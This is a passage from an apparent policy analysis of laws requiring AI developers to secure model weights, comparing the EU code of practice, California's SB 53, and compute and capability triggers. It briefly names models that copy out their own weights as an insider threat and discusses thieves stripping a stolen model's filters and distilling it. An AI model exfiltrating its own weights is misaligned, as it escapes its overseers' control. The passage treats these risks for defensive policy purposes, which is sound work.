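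A thief also gets the model without its filters, so for a hacker the relevant lag is between open models and Mythos, not Fable. UK AISI and CAISI measured roughly this lag when they turned off the filters, but many public comparisons don't measure it.

Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. Developers can train for a test once its questions are known, and Semafor compares such tests to take-home exams. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. By that measure, Epoch's estimate of a 4-month gap would become nearly 8 months. The analysis describes its data as imperfect and notes that the outside companies running the open models may have degraded their performance.

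All these corrections make the lag longer, but none extends it from 4 months to 24. It would get that long only if open models lacked some dangerous ability altogether. Open models can be very uneven. K3 was third in the world at office tasks but a long way behind at writing exploits. A developer that left the most dangerous biology out of its training data could publish a model that was excellent at everything else, and the lag for pathogens might be years.

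GLM-5.3 shows why relying on this is risky. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and added its hacking skill through further training. In about two months, the score on the exploit test rose from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, measured by the two institutes, to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, measured by Z.ai. The change of tester may explain part of that rise, but probably not most of it. Biological skill may be harder to add in this way. A computer can check in seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise on an enormous number of them, whereas checking a laboratory protocol takes days of laboratory work.

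### Distillation

Weight security doesn't stop distillation, which needs only the service's answers. A White House official said that Moonshot built K3 partly by distilling American models (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible (GZERO Media, 2026, *Open vs. closed*). The accusation was about Anthropic's Fable, which had been on sale for little more than a month when K3 came out. That left Moonshot little time to collect the answers and train on them, though it could have used older models as well. According to Transformer, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

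Distillation makes weight security less valuable by shortening the lag. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still see a similar open model appear sooner because it sold millions of answers to a competitor. Closing accounts only partly helps, because a distiller who loses one can switch to another. The House Homeland Security Committee says major Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

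The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so poor at exploits compared with its general ability, because American services may have refused to write any for Moonshot to copy. This is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may not have trained K3 for hacking. Refusals would also protect only against developers who depend on copying, and Z.ai seems to have developed most of GLM-5.3's hacking ability itself.

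Someone who stole the weights could distil the model far more effectively, because they could collect its dangerous answers and see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. A new model learns more from those probabilities than from the finished text. The thief could end up with a smaller model that kept much of the dangerous ability and ran on a single server. A theft could therefore get around both the filters and the high hardware cost that now keeps a model like Mythos away from most criminals.

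## The EU code of practice and California's SB 53: what should trigger the duty to secure weights

A law that requires companies to secure their weights has to identify the models whose theft would add danger. Companies such as Anthropic identify them by testing what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that regulators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26.

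A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per training token. A model with 300 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need 2.7 × 10^25 operations (6 × 300 billion × 15 trillion). That is above Europe's threshold but below 10^26, the threshold California also chose.

### The European code and its exemption

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance by other means. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

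Signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and the buildings and machines that hold them, so that the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised release stay acceptable. Every signatory has to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The commitment doesn't mention trade secrets or Europe's place in the AI race, so it rests almost entirely on the nonproliferation rationale.

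The code requires each company to name the attackers it plans to stop, in light of its models' current and expected capabilities. The list must include outsiders equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also include insiders, among them senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and models that copy out their own weights. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop. On paper, the code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's standard for Claude Opus 4, which left out employees with lasting access to systems that process weights. Companies have to plan for attacks by states only if they count states among their "other expected threat actors".

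The code also lists specific protections, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks and limits on outgoing data. A company can phase them in as its models become more capable. It must define its risk tiers by capability and estimate when its models will reach the next tier, which should give it some time to prepare.

A model is exempt from these requirements if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download, so a model that only equals an open one is still covered. The exemption follows from the idea of marginal risk.

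The wording doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at programming, office work and mathematics, but much better at virology. A comparison of overall ability would exempt the closed model, even though a terrorist group would have good reason to steal it. Elsewhere, the code requires companies to compare models risk by risk before treating one as being as safe as an earlier one, but the security exemption contains no such instruction. However, signatories also agree to interpret the whole text in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the better reading is probably that the exemption applies only if an open model is ahead on every dangerous ability.

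The exemption, read literally, would also count a leaked model, because anyone can download that too. One company's failure to secure its weights could then end another company's duty to secure its own. This is consistent with a marginal-risk approach, but it would be odd to reward an industry for guarding its models badly.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. The duty concerning weights applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

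SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. This presumably includes the weights of models sold as a service, since the weights themselves haven't been released. The law sets no minimum level of security. The developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also redact details to protect its cybersecurity.

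So a company with weak security could apparently comply by describing that security accurately. Publication still has some value, because a company that promises two-person approval for access to weights faces civil penalties if it breaks that promise. But the legally binding promise may not be in the company's best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, says in its scaling policy that it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

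SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers storing a model as well as using it, so it can include the risk of theft. But it counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang stole Mythos and directed each step of its attack on a bank's network, the attack would not seem to fit this part of the definition, even if the bank lost more than $1 billion.

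SB 53 also treats marginal risk differently from the EU code. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This exclusion can cover information in a published textbook, but not information available only from an open-weight model. Under the EU code, a better open model ends the security duty altogether.

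The two differ most on thefts that have already happened. In California a company must report the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A leak like LLaMA's wouldn't qualify. A company could discover that a criminal group had copied its best model and have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone until somebody was hurt, by which time the best chance to recover the copy or warn defenders would have passed. Legislators may have wanted to spare officials many reports of minor breaches, because the same clause covers any unauthorised access to weights. They could have done that by requiring reports only when someone copies a substantial part of the weights.

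| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced general models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | General models above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with a duty to address weight security | Those that sign | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| What they must do | Protect the weights against a minimum set of attackers | Publish a description of their security and follow it |
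| If an open model is better | The duty ends | The duty continues |
| Reporting a theft | Within 5 days | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury |

SB 53 may soon change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that Governor Newsom also asked state agencies for recommendations on broader incident reporting and mandatory independent checks, due in mid-November 2026. The federal government is pushing in the other direction. President Trump's December 2025 order seeks a uniform national AI policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), and a Justice Department task force is targeting AI laws in California and elsewhere.

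New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill as first passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the enacted law with California's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Four models under four triggers

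A law could tie the duty to secure weights to dangerous capability, training compute, commercial value or strategic value. Under a capability trigger, the duty applies if a thief would gain dangerous help they couldn't already get from open models. Under a strategic trigger, it applies if the theft would make a country lose its lead. The table shows how each trigger would apply to four invented models.

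| Model | Dangerous capability | Training compute | Commercial value | Strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable video generator with no dangerous ability | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Cheap specialist biology model that could help someone make a pathogen | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Leading general model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Older general model that open ones have overtaken | No | Yes | A little | No |

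If a competitor steals the video generator, its owner loses a lot of money but the public suffers little harm. The owner already has good reason to protect it, so the nonproliferation rationale gives the public no reason to demand more. Real video generators are somewhat more dangerous, because a thief could remove the filters that stop people from making fake intimate images, which the EU code mentions as a possible risk. Lawmakers who use a capability trigger must therefore still decide how much harm is enough, and California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion would exclude most such abuse.

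The biology model is the hardest case for existing law. Suppose it has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion units of genetic data. By the same rule of thumb, training it takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/240 of the EU's threshold and 1/2,400 of California's. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't be enough to cover it, because both texts apply only to general models. California's legislators recognized part of the problem, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

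Theft matters more for specialist biological models in one respect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that these models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so their safety depends mostly on outside controls, including those on the weights. A thief wouldn't have to train away any refusals.

The model is also harder to guard. At two bytes per weight, the file is only 14 gigabytes. With a transfer limit of 10 megabits per second, stealing a 4-terabyte frontier model would take 37 days, but stealing this file would take about three hours. The owner might also be a university laboratory with no security staff.

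All four triggers apply to the leading general model, so people who disagree about the reasons for security can often agree to protect today's frontier models. They may still disagree about how strong the protection should be and when it can end.

The choice of trigger also determines when the duty to secure the older model ends. The model's training compute never falls, so a compute trigger would require protection for as long as the weights exist. A capability trigger would end the duty once open models could do every dangerous thing the older model can, and the company could then move its security staff to newer models. The company might still choose to protect the older model to keep a few paying customers.

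### How value affects the chance of theft

Commercial value matters to public safety because it attracts thieves, though the table may seem to treat it as irrelevant. *AI Security Priorities* notes that advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and so more likely to suffer theft and other attacks. In the example below, where all the numbers are invented, value affects the chance of a theft but not the harm the theft would do.

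| Model | Yearly chance of theft | Average harm to the public from a theft | Expected public harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| Biology model | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Leading general model | 10% | $5 billion | $500 million |

The leading model is ten times as likely to be stolen as the biology model, so it justifies much more spending on security. The video generator is just as attractive to thieves, but its theft does the public no harm. A model's value can therefore justify stronger security for a dangerous model, but it is a poor reason to impose a duty to secure a harmless one.

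Price probably predicts what a competitor or an ordinary criminal gang will try to steal, but a group that wants to make a pathogen will be interested in the biology model even if it has no market value.

A model's value to its owner also affects how much security the owner will buy if no law requires it. Suppose a theft would cost the owner of the biology model $2 million and the owner of the leading model $2 billion, and that better security would halve the chance of either theft. For the leading model, the security is worth $100 million a year to the owner and $250 million a year to the public, or 2.5 times as much. For the biology model, it is worth $10,000 a year to the owner and $25 million a year to the public, or 2,500 times as much.

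*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators partly on the assumption that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. If the example is roughly right, the mismatch is greatest for models that are dangerous and cheap, and a trigger based on commercial value would exempt those models. SB 53's revenue test creates some of this problem even for large general models. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to describe how it secures the weights.

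### The case against capability triggers

The best argument against a capability trigger is that it comes too late. A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but it knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. SB 53's review clause favours simple definitions that a company can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple, companies can apply it before training, and outsiders can at least estimate how much compute a model used. A capability threshold does badly on all three criteria, since even experts struggle to say whether a model has crossed it.

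Late notice is a serious problem because good security takes months to build, and security against the most capable states could take many years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

A capability trigger also misses abilities that nobody thought to test for, so it can leave unprotected a large model that a compute trigger would cover regardless of test results. If a developer publicly reports that a model is dangerous, thieves learn which one to steal. People tried to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

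Appealing to several motives could also raise more money for security. Suppose strong security for a model costs $300 million a year. Its owner would pay $100 million to protect its revenue, and a government would pay $150 million to protect the national lead and another $100 million to keep the model from terrorists. Together these sums would more than cover the cost, though none would be enough alone. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, and legislators may well find it easier to vote for that money if the purpose includes staying ahead of China. Insisting on nonproliferation as the only reason could therefore lead to worse security.

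This last point is right about funding, but it doesn't determine what should trigger the duty. A government can pay for security for several reasons and still use capability to decide which models must have it. The motives also affect where the money goes. Funds meant to protect a national lead will tend to go to securing the newest model, and are unlikely to reach the university laboratory with the biology model.

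### The weaknesses of compute

Compute deals with the problem of timing, but it has become a worse measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives several reasons. Better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it use more compute on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Distillation produces a capable model with much less compute than training one from scratch, and fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. California counts fine-tuning in its total, but an extra 1 per cent will rarely push a model over the threshold.

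In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, efficiency triples every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A model with that ability would then be far below California's threshold and just above Europe's, which it would soon fall below too.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, because the largest companies keep using more compute. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter warned about this when the Commission published it. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They ask the Commission to consider raising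 the threshold and to explore thresholds based on capability.

A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss new, efficient models that are dangerous while still covering old, inefficient ones that aren't. Raising the threshold exempts more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it covers more of both.

### Compute as a filter and capability as the test

Lawmakers don't have to choose between the two. They can use compute to decide which models need early protection and testing, and capability to decide how much security each model needs after that. It could work in three stages:

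1. Before training, any company that plans to exceed the compute line puts basic weight security in place and agrees to test the model.
2. As training proceeds, the tests determine which attackers the company has to stop. A company that expects to reach a higher threshold starts building the stronger defences in advance.
3. When open models match all of a model's dangerous abilities, the duty ends.

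The EU code comes fairly close to this for general models. It includes the compute presumption, capability-based risk tiers, forecasts of when a company will reach the next tier, and an exemption for models that open models have overtaken. California has the compute line but lets each company set its own thresholds and level of security.

The filter would still miss the cheap biology model, but its training data could provide a different early signal. A developer knows what data it plans to use before training begins, just as it knows its compute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data into levels by how hazardous they are, with stricter controls at higher levels. Researchers would use the sensitive data for AI training inside "trusted research environments", which admit only approved people and projects and check what leaves. If the resulting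 weights stayed in the same environment, a small laboratory could rely on its host's security instead of building its own. The paper's proposal covers data, and extending it to weights seems a natural further step.

The capability test has to be specific enough to enforce. For hacking, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a series of minimum levels, including a yes-or-no test of whether a model can complete an entire simulated network attack. No model from before 2026 had done so. A yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a score that must exceed a chosen number. The paper warns that the rule must also specify how much computing power the model may use during the test, because a model that fails with little may succeed with more.

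The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row and wrongly passing as safe. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4 per cent.

Even a good test of this kind isn't enough on its own to trigger the duty. The open-weight Kimi K3 can sometimes complete a whole simulated attack too, so many closed models that reach the same threshold will give a thief no new capability, and the third stage has to exclude them from the duty. The test would also have to distinguish K3's occasional success from the much higher success rates of the best closed models, which is a reason to use several levels instead of one.

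Someone outside the company also has to check the results. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn. The EU code's instruction to choose attackers according to a model's capabilities is one such principle. California gives companies even more freedom, but Moses points out that none of California's current laws requires AI developers to be audited. Without outside checks, a capability trigger depends on each company's willingness to report unfavorable results about its own model.

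The filter does make developers protect every large model until its tests are finished, including models that turn out to be harmless. This is a small burden for a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It would want most of that basic security anyway to keep competitors from stealing the model.
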